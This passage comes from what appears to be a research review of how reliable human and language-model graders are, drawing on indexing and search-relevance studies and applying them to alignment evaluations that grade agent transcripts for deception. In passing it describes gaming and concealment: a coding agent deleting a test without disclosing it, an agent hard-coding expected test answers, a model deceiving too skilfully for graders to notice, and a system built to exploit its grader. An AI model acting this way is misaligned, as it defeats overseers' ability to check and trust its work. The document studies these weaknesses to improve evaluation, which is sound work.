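| 0.7 | 80% | 81% | 81% |

Shared mistakes also make unanimous verdicts much less trustworthy. If the five graders made independent mistakes, a unanimous label would be wrong about 0.1% of the time. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.7, it would be wrong about 14% of the time, and the graders would be unanimous on 80% of items. A team that sent only split votes to a human reviewer would miss all of these unanimous errors.

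Yang and colleagues measured the correlation in juries made of repeated runs of one model. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead graders, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Predictions of the juries' accuracy were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independence, but only 0.8 points when they used the measured correlation. Results on a second dataset were similar, so the statistical model seems to describe voting well.

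The most striking example is weaker evidence than it looks. For the smallest Qwen3 model, accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a small rise that may be noise. This grader was wrong more often than right, so taking the majority of five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%.

In the psychosis study, a vote among three different models did no better than the best single model (kappas of 0.74 and 0.75). A vote can still be useful if nobody knows in advance which grader is best.

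### Models that agreed more than examiners did

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three qualified examiners and 26 models scored the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. They all used the same questions, official grading regulation and reference answers. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among three leading models but only 0.36 among the examiners. Someone who treated agreement as evidence of quality would conclude that those three models were better graders than the examiners.

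On ten of the answers, however, alpha was 0.75 for both groups. The whole gap came from the other five, all responses to one question about company directors. Some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the regulation does not specify how to grade that omission. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 gave scores in or near the higher range, and none consistently gave scores in the lower one.

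We don't know whether the stricter examiner was right, so this isn't evidence that the models were wrong. But their alpha would have been just as high if the stricter reading had been correct. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also point out that researchers who choose a grader for its agreement with a human panel will tend to reject any grader that takes the minority's view. The sample is tiny, and the low human alpha depends on how one examiner treated one question.

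### TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the AI safety research proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Ten researchers scored proposals written by a Claude model, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Researchers who had not taken part in that discussion agreed with the researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time.

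Nineteen models scored between 41% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The margin of error was about ten points either way, so only the best model, Fable 5, could be distinguished from chance, and only narrowly.

The models also shared a mistake. Each proposal was a response to a question about a research problem, and in 18 of the pairs both proposals answered the same question. On those pairs, 16 of the 19 models scored between 22% and 36%, well below chance, while the researchers agreed with the labels 82% of the time. Fable 5, for example, scored 31% on these pairs and 69% on the other 74 when it could see the questions. The 16 included models from all eight developers in the test. Baig and colleagues found that the models focused on how well each proposal answered the question, against the rubric's instructions. A majority vote among these models would probably have picked the wrong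 proposal on most of these pairs.

Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, and the models' mistakes are related, so the 16 low scores are not independent evidence. Better evidence for the explanation is that accuracy on these pairs rose for 16 of the 19 models when the researchers hid the question. In five models they examined more closely, it rose by an average of 17 points.

Cooper's objection applies to the human labels too. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on only 53% of the pairs they had both ranked, barely better than chance. Discussion could have produced agreement without making anyone more accurate, so it matters that Baig and colleagues checked the labels against people outside each discussion. But all ten researchers came from two organisations and may share some assumptions. They also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. A reader of *TASTE*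 objected in a comment that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Another approach is to score judgment by its results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems and scored them by how much computing they needed to match the best human expert. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much as the experts. This result is compatible with the one in *TASTE*, because running experiments is a different skill from choosing between proposals and *TASTE* did not test Opus 5.5. But low agreement with experts does not always mean poor judgment.

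### Graders from different families

Choosing graders from different model families, with different developers and training, is a common suggestion for reducing shared mistakes, and it partly works. On the larger leaderboard in Kim and colleagues' study, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies, and a shared architecture added about 8 points. Choosing models that differ in both respects would therefore lower the rate of agreement on wrong answers from roughly 54% to 40%, which is still about three times the rate for random choice.

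On the other leaderboard, being from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only 2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models. If a team replaced two weak graders from one company with two strong graders from different companies, the new graders would make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes could be more alike.

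Juries of different models had the same limitation in the tests by Yang and colleagues. They were less accurate than they would have been if their members had made independent mistakes, and the researchers concluded that mixing model families is not enough when every grader receives the same prompt. They also had pairs of models debate their verdicts. A small Qwen3 model that debated with GLM-5.1, a stronger model from another developer, reached 89.7% accuracy on LLMBar. But GLM-5.1 had scored 90.0% alone, so the debate was no better than using the stronger grader. The researchers also kept no record of answers that the software failed to read, which makes the debate results hard to interpret.

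Using graders from different families is therefore worthwhile, but their agreement should count for much less than agreement between independent graders. When the mistake comes from the prompt, changing what the graders see may help more. In *TASTE*, models from eight developers made the same mistake when they saw the question, and hiding it helped most of them. A team could similarly give one grader the full transcript and another only the agent's actions, without the agent's own account of them. Both graders could still miss the same deception, and their agreement would look reassuring, so a person needs to check at least some of the unanimous verdicts.

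## The view that some items have no single correct label

Graders can share a mistake only if the item has a correct label. Several theorists of indexing have denied that a document has one correct set of terms, and a rubric for grading an AI system can likewise allow more than one correct label for an item. If these theorists are right, competent graders can sometimes disagree without any of them being wrong. A test that counts such disagreement as error will give higher scores to graders that happen to settle doubtful cases the way the human raters do.

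### Terms that depend on the reader

In a well-known example from 1951, the American librarian Jesse Shera wrote that a tree is an organism to a botanist, something beautiful to a landscape architect, a sign of divine goodness to a theologian, and a source of income to a lumberman. Each cares about different properties of the tree, and Shera concluded that it has no essence on which to base a classification.

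Lancaster's textbook gives only two basic rules for indexing. Indexers should include every topic that the document treats in substance and that interests the users, and they should index each topic as specifically as the vocabulary allows and the users need. Both rules depend on the users, so indexers can't apply them until someone decides who the users are.

For Soergel, the right index terms also depend on the reader. As Golub and colleagues explain, Soergel's 1994 analysis distinguished three kinds of relevance. A document is topically relevant if it helps with a question, pertinent if the person asking can also understand and apply it, and useful if it adds to what that person already knows. A textbook chapter on kappa could meet all three criteria for a student but not be useful to a statistician, who probably knows the material already.

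If correctness depends on a library's policy, including which readers it chooses to serve, this view is compatible with Soergel's claim that correct indexing has to be consistent. Good indexers at the same library should then agree, though they may disagree with good indexers at a library that serves different readers.

Hjørland argues that indexers also differ because they hold different views of the subject itself. For example, Swift, Winn and Bramer reported in 1973 on an attempt to index the literature of the sociology of education with PRECIS, a British system that builds subject statements from standard parts. The sociologists found several competing standpoints in their field, although information specialists tended to assume that everyone in a field uses its terms from the same standpoint. The sociologists concluded that indexing based on an imaginary consensus would distort the documents.

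Krarup and Boserup (1982) had two sociologists describe the subjects of 100 sociology books. The sociologists differed less from each other than from the British National Bibliography, whose indexers had no special knowledge of sociology. This result fits Hjørland's view, since people with similar training may read a book in similar ways. But it also fits the simpler explanation that the sociologists understood the books better than the indexers did. A third sociologist from a rival school might have disagreed with both sociologists.

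Hjørland does not conclude that all terms are equally good. The US National Library of Medicine's program was wrong on any theory when it indexed articles under apple trees because of a simile.

### Fugmann's essences and Frohmann's rules

Robert Fugmann took the opposite view in a series of works that began in 1979. He proposed five axioms of indexing, under which an indexer should select the essence of a document and describe it faithfully and predictably. Predictability is a strong argument for consistency, because readers can't find a book if they can't guess the terms it is indexed under. Lancaster called the axioms "eminently sensible" in a 1994 review, even though they conflict with the view that the right terms depend on the users.

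But a convention that indexers and readers both know would provide the same predictability without requiring documents to have essences. Bernd Frohmann made a related argument in 1990, against researchers who hoped to discover the rules that indexers follow unconsciously. He argued that people construct the rules of indexing to serve a purpose. An instruction to state a text's subject concisely is so vague that indexers have to interpret it, and they do so differently. Frohmann wanted rules precise enough to justify a choice of term, to serve as a standard of correctness and to train indexers.

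Under one fairly precise rule, indexers assign a subject only if it takes up at least 20% of the document. Two librarians who disagreed about whether to add "research process" to the German book on research ethics could settle the matter by counting pages. However, the rule would leave out the topic of a short passage even if the passage was the best available account of it. This is another form of Cooper's objection, since a label can be correct under a precise rule without being useful.

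The same is true of rubrics. The rule "label the transcript deceptive if the agent deleted a test without disclosing it" would settle the case of the coding agent. It would also pass an agent that left the tests alone but wrote a function to recognise their inputs and return the expected answers.

### What happens when raters must choose one label

Guerdan and colleagues use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a single rater considers more than one label reasonable. They attribute it either to ambiguity, when the rater lacks context about the item, or to vagueness, when the criterion's definition is incomplete. The transcript of the deleted test is a case of vagueness, because the grader has all the facts but no complete definition of deception.

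Most tests of graders use forced choice, in which raters have to pick one label. Suppose two graders read 100 transcripts and agree that 10 are deceptive, 75 are not, and 15 could reasonably get either label. One grader gives the agent the benefit of the doubt in all 15 cases, and the other labels all 15 deceptive. Although they have the same view of every transcript, they will report deception rates of 10% and 25%, and the kappa between them will be 0.50.

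Researchers also cannot recover the raters' views from their forced choices. If 60% of raters label a transcript "deceptive", perhaps 60% accept only that label and 40% accept only the other. Or perhaps 20% accept only "deceptive" and 80% accept both, with half of these picking each one. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the underlying views only if the task has an option for every combination of labels that a rater might accept. A yes-or-no question needs one more option, such as "maybe", with an instruction to use it when both answers are reasonable. A score from 0 to 5 would need 63 options in total.

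Where extra options are impractical, they recommend asking each rater for a response set, meaning every label the rater finds reasonable. The evaluator then compares how often people and the grader include each label. For example, suppose 80% of people include "deceptive" and 50% include "not deceptive", while the grader includes "deceptive" in 100% of repeated runs and "not deceptive" in 30%. The squared error for this transcript is 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08. The best grader has the lowest average error across transcripts.

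Guerdan and colleagues tested the approach on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. In a preprint with eight commercial models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first for toxicity under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh. With response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% worse at matching people's decisions about which outputs to filter. In the published version, with nine models, they reported that the largest loss from choosing a grader by forced choice was 31%.

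The rankings changed because the models handled doubtful cases differently. On a test of whether summaries were fluent, the researchers estimated how often a model that chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. The estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. Forced choice was not always misleading, though. On one task about whether one sentence follows from another, it led to the same choice of grader as the researchers' measure of practical performance.

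The experiment's main weakness is that it had no human response sets. The people in the original datasets had given only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated their response sets, using the range of behaviour they had seen in the models. The results therefore show how far rankings could shift if people settle doubtful cases in ways similar to the models, but we don't know whether they do.

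Response sets also let the user of an evaluation decide how to count doubtful cases. A developer screening a model before release might count every transcript with a reasonable deceptive reading, which would be 25% in the example above. Someone who wanted to accuse the developer of deceiving its users should probably count only the 10% with no innocent reading.

### Disagreement about a model specification

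Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three graders the full text of OpenAI's specification of how its models should behave and had them judge 5,000 responses from those models. The requests forced a choice between two values. For example, one user wanted a paragraph telling a company's board that a move to the cloud would definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats.

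Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of graders agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.42.

Strictness explains only part of this disagreement. The two models disagreed on 32% of responses, but if Claude 4 Sonnet had applied the same standard as o3 only more strictly, they would have disagreed on about 13%, the difference between their rates. The published figures imply that Claude 4 Sonnet flagged and o3 passed about 23% of all responses, while the reverse happened for about 10%.

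In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college, and the model supplied one. The grader o3 passed the response because its science was correct, but Claude 4 Sonnet flagged it because leaving out two well-established theories made it less accurate. In another case, a user asked the model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the refusal because the specification lets a model push back like a conscientious employee. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged it because the specification also lets users transform their own material.

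Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations rather than oversight or error. Their conclusion is convincing for the cases they print, where each grader could cite a relevant principle. But they designed the requests to be difficult, so agreement on ordinary requests would probably be higher.

They also found requests for which the specification seemed to contradict itself. For some risky questions with a possible research use, answering would break a safety principle and refusing would break the instruction to assume good intentions. OpenAI would have to decide which principle comes first, because a more careful grader can't resolve the conflict.

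The treatment of split verdicts had a large effect on the results. Zhang and colleagues counted how often all five OpenAI models broke the specification on the requests where the models' behavior differed most. The rate was 9.7% if a majority of graders had to object to a response, and 49.4% if one objection was enough.

### Did human annotations remove ambiguity or impose a reading?

Privacy is another area where the right label depends on people's expectations. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on 1,350 pairs of responses by AI agents that send messages for their users. The annotators marked whether each response leaked sensitive information or omitted something needed for the task, and explained their answers.

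In one scenario, a user asked an agent to request a $12,500 grant from a foundation for a health fair, using the latest budget figures from a banking tool. The email GPT-5.5 wrote gave the budget but also mentioned the organisation's checking balance of $5,423.15. Tamber and colleagues count this as a leak because the foundation needed only the budget. A fundraiser might answer that it is normal to mention a low balance when asking for money.

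Annotators agreed on 78% of labels for leaks (kappa 0.56) and 76% for omissions (kappa 0.12). Tamber and colleagues attribute the low kappa for omissions largely to their rarity, since annotators marked only 16.5% of responses as omitting something. But the same figures imply that when one annotator marked an omission, another did so only about 27% of the time. The annotators could not see the agent's tool results or memories, so they had to judge omissions mostly by comparing the two responses, which probably contributed to the disagreement.

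Four model graders then labelled new responses to the 200 test scenarios, with and without seeing the human annotations of earlier responses to the same scenario. With the annotations, kappa rose for every pair of graders, and the average rose from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 for omissions.

Clear guidance might have had this effect even if it was wrong, so Tamber and colleagues also labelled 60 responses themselves. When graders saw annotations for only the other response in each pair, their average kappa with these gold labels rose from 0.45 to 0.54 for leaks and from 0.29 to 0.37 for omissions. This suggests that the annotations corrected some errors, but the evidence is weak because the sample is small and two of the four graders did slightly worse on omissions.

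The graders' agreement on leaks rose by 0.24 with each other but by only 0.09 with the gold labels. Better accuracy by the researchers' standard could account for most of the increase in agreement between graders, so the gap may not be a sign that the annotations imposed a reading. By the earlier formula for independent mistakes, the kappa between graders should rise roughly in line with the square of their kappa with the gold labels. The kappa with the gold labels rose from 0.45 to 0.54, which increases its square by 44%, and the kappa between graders rose by 51%. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different responses.

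That standard is still one reading of what privacy requires. The gold labels can't show that someone with stricter or looser expectations is wrong, and Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that combining people's preferences can hide legitimate disagreement. They may also have removed some contested cases when selecting scenarios, because they kept a pair only if three models all judged that at least one of its responses leaked.

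The annotations therefore probably corrected errors where people mostly agreed and imposed a reading where people were divided. A more direct test would take scenarios that divided the annotators and show a grader only the annotations from people who saw a leak, then only those from people who did not. If the grader's verdict on a new response changed with the group, the annotations would be imposing a reading; if not, they would more likely be supplying useful facts about the scenario.

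### How to tell an ambiguous item from a grader's error

The easiest check is to compare the graders' written reasons. If two graders rely on the same facts but apply the rule differently, the item is probably ambiguous, as with the home-school curriculum, where both graders noticed the missing topics. If one grader gets a fact wrong, the grader is in error. A grader that passed the coding agent because "it changed only the function" would have missed the deleted test, which is a mistake under any reading of the rubric. Written reasons are imperfect evidence, though, since a model can give a plausible justification for a label it reached in some other way.

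Another check is to clarify the rule and grade the item again, preferably once under each reading of the rule. A report could count as deceptive only if it contains a false statement, or it could count as deceptive if it would leave a reasonable user with a false belief. A grader that interpreted the deleted-test transcript correctly should answer "not deceptive" under the first rule and "deceptive" under the second. If it gives the same answer twice, it has either missed something in the transcript or failed to apply the rule. The evaluator still has to choose one version and test it on new transcripts, because added definitions did not reliably help the indexers in Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva's study.

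The evaluator can also collect every label that raters find acceptable. This takes human raters more effort, but they may not have to do it for the whole dataset. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, an evaluator with both a forced choice and a response set for 100 items could choose graders almost as well as one with complete response sets.

Response sets reveal items on which one person can see two reasonable answers, but not the disagreement Hjørland describes, in which each person sees only one answer and finds it obvious. For example, the strictest examiner in the study of the Thai bar exam might well have rejected the others' scores as unreasonable. In such cases, the evaluator also needs the written reasons.

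| What the evaluator finds | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Most raters accept both labels | Vague rule or missing context | Clarify the rule, supply the context or report a range |
| Each rater accepts only one label, and they cite the same facts | Different views of what the rule requires | Decide which view the evaluation will use, and say so |
| One grader misstates the transcript | Error | Correct the label and count it against the grader |
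| A grader's label stays the same when a change in the rule should reverse it | Missed fact or ignored rule | Have a person read the transcript |

It is better to keep ambiguous items in the test of a grader, accept either label as correct, and report separately how often the grader chose each one. Ordinary transcripts will also contain ambiguous items, and a grader that always labels them the same way will shift the reported rate of deception.

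## The view that disagreement rarely changes which system ranks higher

The first recorded test of search systems ended because the groups running it could not agree on which documents were relevant. Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, describes the test, drawing on a 1956 report by C. D. Gull. Two American organisations, the Armed Services Technical Information Agency and Documentation Inc., had competing methods of indexing. Each indexed the same 15,000 documents, searched them for answers to 98 requests and judged what it found. One group counted 2,200 documents as relevant and the other 1,998, with little overlap. After each group had reconsidered the other's choices, they still agreed on only 30.9%.

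Later researchers avoided the problem by relying on a single judge for each request. This only hides disagreement, because another judge might have produced a different result. Their work led to the view that a different judge would change the systems' scores but usually not their order. The same may be true when a model grader compares AI systems.

### How a search system gets its score

Most tests of search systems follow the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs every year. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes the procedure. Every system searches the same collection for the same queries. The organisers pool the documents that each system ranked highest, and the person who wrote the query decides which of them are relevant. Documents outside the pool normally count as irrelevant. The judging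 for one search task typically takes six contractors two to four weeks.

These relevance judgments are the answer key. Suppose the assessor marks eight documents as relevant to a query, and system X has four of them in its first ten results while system Y has three. X's precision is 40% and Y's is 30%. A stricter assessor might accept only four of the eight, including two that X found and one that Y found. Precision would fall to 20% for X and 10% for Y, but X would still rank higher. If the assessor had accepted the other four instead, the two systems would have tied at 20%.

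Many tests use a more elaborate score called nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which gives more credit for highly relevant documents and for placing relevant documents near the top of the list. A perfect ranking scores 1. Whatever the measure, a system's final score is its average over all the queries.

Researchers often use Kendall's tau to compare the rankings that two sets of judgments produce. Tau is the share of pairs of systems that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share in the opposite order. A tau of 0.90 means that 5% of the pairs are in the opposite order.

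### Experiments with a second set of judges

People disagree about relevance roughly as much as indexers disagree about terms. Saracevic puts the typical overlap between different groups of judges at about 30%, although experts under laboratory conditions can reach 80%. People are also not very consistent with themselves. In a 1964 study by Resnick and Savage, 46 technical professionals judged the same reports and patents twice, a month apart. Their two sets of judgments agreed 54% of the time when they read full documents and 70% when they saw only the citations.

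Much of the disagreement seems to be about how relevant a document must be to count as relevant. When Sormunen had students re-judge 5,271 TREC documents in 2002, they rejected 25% of those that TREC had marked relevant and called another 36% only marginally relevant. They accepted just 1% of the documents that TREC had rejected.

A researcher can test whether such disagreement matters by scoring the same systems with two people's judgments and comparing the rankings. Few have done so, because a second set of judgments is expensive, as *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) points out. Saracevic found only seven such studies.

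In the earliest study, from 1968, Lesk and Salton had eight people judge the relevance of 1,268 abstracts to their own queries and then to queries the others had written. Three search techniques ranked in the same order whichever judgments the researchers used. Cleverdon (1970) had three aerodynamics experts re-judge documents from the Cranfield tests, a British comparison of indexing methods. Kazhdan (1979) compared one expert's judgments with those of a group of 30, and Burgin (1992) used four sets of judgments on medical articles. Wallis and Thom (1996) compared two techniques on computer science papers.

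*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) reports the largest experiments. In one, two additional assessors re-judged documents for each TREC query. In the other, people at the University of Waterloo independently judged more than 13,000 documents.

| Experiment | Queries | Systems or methods | Agreement on relevant documents | Effect of changing the judges |
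|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesk and Salton | 48 | 3 | 30% | Same order |
| Cleverdon | 42 | 19 | – | Rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with the original order |
| Kazhdan | 60 | 7 | – | Same order, with one exception |
| Burgin | 100 | 6 | 40% | No noticeable difference on average |
| Wallis and Thom | 7 | 2 | 48% | Order changed |
| Voorhees, additional assessors | 49 | 33 | 30% | Occasional swaps |
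| Voorhees, Waterloo | 50 | 74 | 33% | Occasional swaps |

Lesk and Salton's result is weak evidence on its own, because three techniques can be ranked in only six orders. Voorhees's experiments are much more convincing, because 33 systems form 528 pairs and 74 systems form 2,701, and few of these pairs changed order. The 30% agreement in her first experiment is low partly because it measures overlap among all three assessors, and overlap tends to fall as more people take part.

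### Why averaging protects the ranking

Two effects keep the ranking stable. First, a strict assessor lowers every system's score and a lenient one raises them all, so the difference between two systems changes less than their scores do. Second, an assessor's odd decisions may help system X on one query and system Y on the next, so they largely cancel out over many queries.

A simple model shows how much the number of queries matters. Suppose X beats Y by the same margin on every query under one assessor's judgments. A second assessor's judgments shift the margin on each query by a random amount, independent of the other queries, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Over n queries, the standard deviation of the average shift is 0.15 / √n. The table gives the probability that Y scores higher under the second assessor.

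| Queries | X ahead by 0.05 | X ahead by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 47% |
| 7 | 19% | 43% |
| 50 | 1% | 32% |

With 50 queries, a clear difference between systems is almost safe from a change of assessor, but a small one is not.

The model assumes that the shifts are random. If an assessor prefers the kind of document that X tends to retrieve, the shifts all favour X and more queries will not help. Soboroff and two colleagues found an extreme case of this in 2001. They were surprised that different judges produced the same rankings, so they marked documents in the pool as relevant at random to see how bad the judgments could get before the rankings changed. With these random judgments, the best systems ranked among the worst.

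Aslam and Savell explained the result in 2003. Random labels make the test measure popularity, so a system does well by retrieving what the other systems retrieve. The best systems find relevant documents that the others miss, so their results look as unusual as those of the worst systems. Some kinds of bad labels can therefore change the rankings, even though the rankings hold up when competent people disagree.

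### Where the ranking does change

Burgin found many noticeable differences between the four sets of judgments for single queries, even though the averages barely changed. One person's judgments are therefore not a reliable way to tell which system handles a particular query better.

The model would also predict the reversal that Wallis and Thom found, because they had only seven queries and the two techniques had similar scores under every set of judgments. Their result is a warning for anyone comparing two similar systems on a few test cases, but it does not really contradict the larger experiments.

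Voorhees found a different kind of exception in a 2001 study of web searches, in which assessors distinguished highly relevant pages from relevant ones. The systems best at finding highly relevant pages were not the best at finding relevant pages in general. More queries would not have removed this difference, because the two standards measure different abilities. An alignment evaluation could have the same problem. A model that often exaggerates a little and a model that occasionally tells a serious lie could swap ranks depending on whether the rubric counts every misleading statement or only the serious ones.

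Stephen Harter made a broader objection in 1996, arguing that researchers could no longer simply assume that their results were unaffected by the many circumstances that change relevance judgments. He knew of the experiments by Lesk and Salton, Cleverdon, Kazhdan and Burgin, but mostly dismissed them because they did not involve the variables associated with real users.

Harter's objection resembles Cooper's objection to indexing consistency, because comparing laboratory judges with each other cannot show how far they all differ from real searchers. Voorhees, in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, accepts that laboratory tests abstract away from real users, but argues that they give researchers more control and have led to many techniques that also worked in practice. This practical success is the best answer to Harter, though it supports the tests as a whole more than any particular ranking.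 Saracevic thought the experiments' results were too consistent to dismiss, but that there were too few experiments to prove that disagreement has no effect.

### Language models as relevance assessors

When language models became able to judge relevance, researchers repeated the argument with a model in place of the second judge. In 2023, GPT-3.5 re-judged the documents from a TREC task, and the resulting ranking of systems had a tau of 0.86 with the official one. Faggioli and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, nevertheless advised against replacing human judges, mainly because a language model is not a person with a need for information and because evaluation becomes circular if similar models both run the search and judge the results.

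The case for replacing human assessors with models is largely, but not entirely, about cost. Researchers at Microsoft reported that a model's labels for Bing searches were more accurate than those of any outside labeller, and far cheaper. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Microsoft's method as free software, and TREC used it that year alongside human assessors. The rankings of 75 systems based on the model's judgments and on the assessors' judgments had a tau of 0.89. Upadhyay and several colleagues concluded that the automatic judgments could replace manual ones for measuring a system's overall performance. They also found no clear benefit from having people refine the model's judgments.

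Other studies have found the same combination of poor labels and good rankings. Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025), in *TRUE*, had Llama models apply a detailed rubric to three TREC datasets. Kappa with human labels was only about 0.20 to 0.46, depending on the dataset and on how they grouped the four grades. But when they scored systems by nDCG over the first ten results, the rankings based on the larger model's labels correlated above 0.95 with those based on human labels. On the newest dataset, the correlation was only about 0.35 when they instead scored systems by the position of the first relevant document.

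The latest test used Jev, a model that returns structured decisions instead of text. Fernandes and Pereira (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, compared Jev's labels with the existing labels in four collections and found exact matches for 53% to 65% of documents. In the two collections where they also ranked search systems, tau was between 0.90 and 0.93.

The most extreme example uses no grader and treats every document without a human judgment as irrelevant. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues, 2025) examined this traditional shortcut among other ways of labelling such documents. Krippendorff's alpha with the human labels was −0.34, which is worse than chance. Yet the resulting ranking of systems had an average correlation of 0.70 with the human ranking when the score was precision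 or recall over the first 50 results.

This result is limited evidence that labels hardly matter, because the rankings still used human judgments of up to 256 documents per query and the shortcut supplied only the rest. The correlation also fell to between 0.33 and 0.52 when the score covered only the first ten results, which are the ones most people look at.

Language models did better than the shortcut in the same study. Their alphas ranged from 0.32 to 0.58, and most of their rankings correlated with the human ones at 0.8 or more. Gienapp and colleagues think the rankings stayed similar because the models were more lenient than people but equally lenient towards every system. They conclude that alpha indicates the quality of the labels better than the correlation between rankings does. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) lists relying on that correlation among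 the common mistakes in evaluation with language models, because a high correlation can hide serious disagreement over individual labels.

### When systems can use the grader

A correlation over all systems can also hide disagreement about the best ones. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalysed the TREC results behind the tau of 0.89. Some of the 75 systems were so much worse than the others that any reasonable grader would have ranked them near the bottom. Among the 20 best, tau was only 0.51, so the model and the human assessors disagreed on which system was better in 24% of pairs. To show progress, researchers have to compare their work with these leading systems.

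This comparison is a little unfair to the model. The leading systems had similar scores, and people had judged only 27 queries, so a second group of human assessors would probably have reordered some of those systems too. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge possible noise but do not report how much two groups of people would have disagreed.

Noise is less likely to explain the ranking of one system, which a Waterloo team built to exploit the grader. The team pooled the results of 15 ordinary searches, had GPT-4o judge the documents and sorted them by its judgments. The system ranked fifth under the automatic judgments and 28th under human ones.

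Soboroff argues that this weakness is built into the method, because judging relevance and searching are the same task. A model that can judge whether a document is relevant can also sort documents by relevance, so a developer could use the grader as the search system and get a perfect score. Fernandes and Pereira, for example, also used Jev to reorder the results of a keyword search, and nDCG rose from 0.33 to 0.63. Another language model produced the answer key for that collection, so part of the gain may only show that the two models judge relevance similarly.

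Clarke and Dietz simulated every team using the UMBRELA labels to reorder its results, then scored the systems again.

| Systems compared | Tau with human ranking, original systems | Tau with human ranking, after every system used the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

Among the top five systems, the grader and the human assessors disagreed about which was better in seven of the ten pairs. Reordering also raised the systems' scores with the human assessors, so the systems had improved. But the grader scored them far too high. It gave 12 systems an nDCG above 0.95, while the same systems scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with the human assessors.

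Soboroff also argues that no system can score higher than the answer key. If a new system finds a relevant document that the key marks as irrelevant, it loses points for a correct result. A test with labels from one model will therefore underrate any better model that comes later. Soboroff accepts that human judgments limit scores in the same way, but search systems exist to serve people, so human performance is at least a sensible target.

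The argument has an exception when the grader has more information than the systems it grades. Gienapp and colleagues built such graders by training a small classifier for each query on one person's judgments. The classifiers' alphas were 0.81 to 0.88, far above those of the general-purpose models. Each classifier works for only one query, so it can't be used as a search engine.

Soboroff's ceiling is more worrying in alignment evaluations. A search system that is better than the answer key scores too low, but a model that deceives too skilfully for the grader to notice scores too high on honesty. It may even rank above a model that deceives less often but more clumsily.

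### Rankings and rates in alignment evaluations

Some questions in alignment are about rankings, such as which of two training methods produces less flattery, or whether a new version of a model is more honest than the last. Other questions can't be answered with a stable ranking because they are about rates, such as how often one model deceives its users and whether that is rare enough for release.

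Language models and people can disagree widely about which documents are relevant and still rank search systems similarly. In *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues, 2026), a study of Brazilian legal search, four auditors and three language models judged the same 812 pairs of queries and documents. Based on the auditors' averaged judgments, 37% of the documents were at least partly relevant, and no individual auditor went above 43%. GPT-5 mini labelled about 74% at least partly relevant. Yet rankings of 15 search systems based on the models' labels often had a tau above 0.90 with the human ranking, and some were closer to it than rankings based on a single auditor's judgments.

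If the same grader had been labelling deception instead of relevance, it would have ranked two models fairly well by how often they deceive but estimated the rates themselves very badly. Even the ranking might have been less reliable than these results suggest. The high correlations were for nDCG and the position of the first relevant document. Correlations were lower for precision and recall, which count each document as either relevant or not, and a deception rate is also a count of yes-or-no labels. Eight of the 15 systems were variants of one keyword method, so the test covered less variety than 15 separate methods would have.

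A short formula separates the two questions. Let π be the true share of deceptive transcripts, s the share of deceptive transcripts that the grader flags, and f the share of honest ones that it flags by mistake. Then

flagged rate = sπ + f(1 − π)

If a grader flags a share s of deceptive transcripts and a share f of honest ones, and these shares are the same for two models, the difference between the models' flagged rates is (s − f) times the difference between their true rates of deception. When s is greater than f, the flagged rates therefore rank the models correctly, apart from sampling error, even though the rates themselves can be badly wrong.

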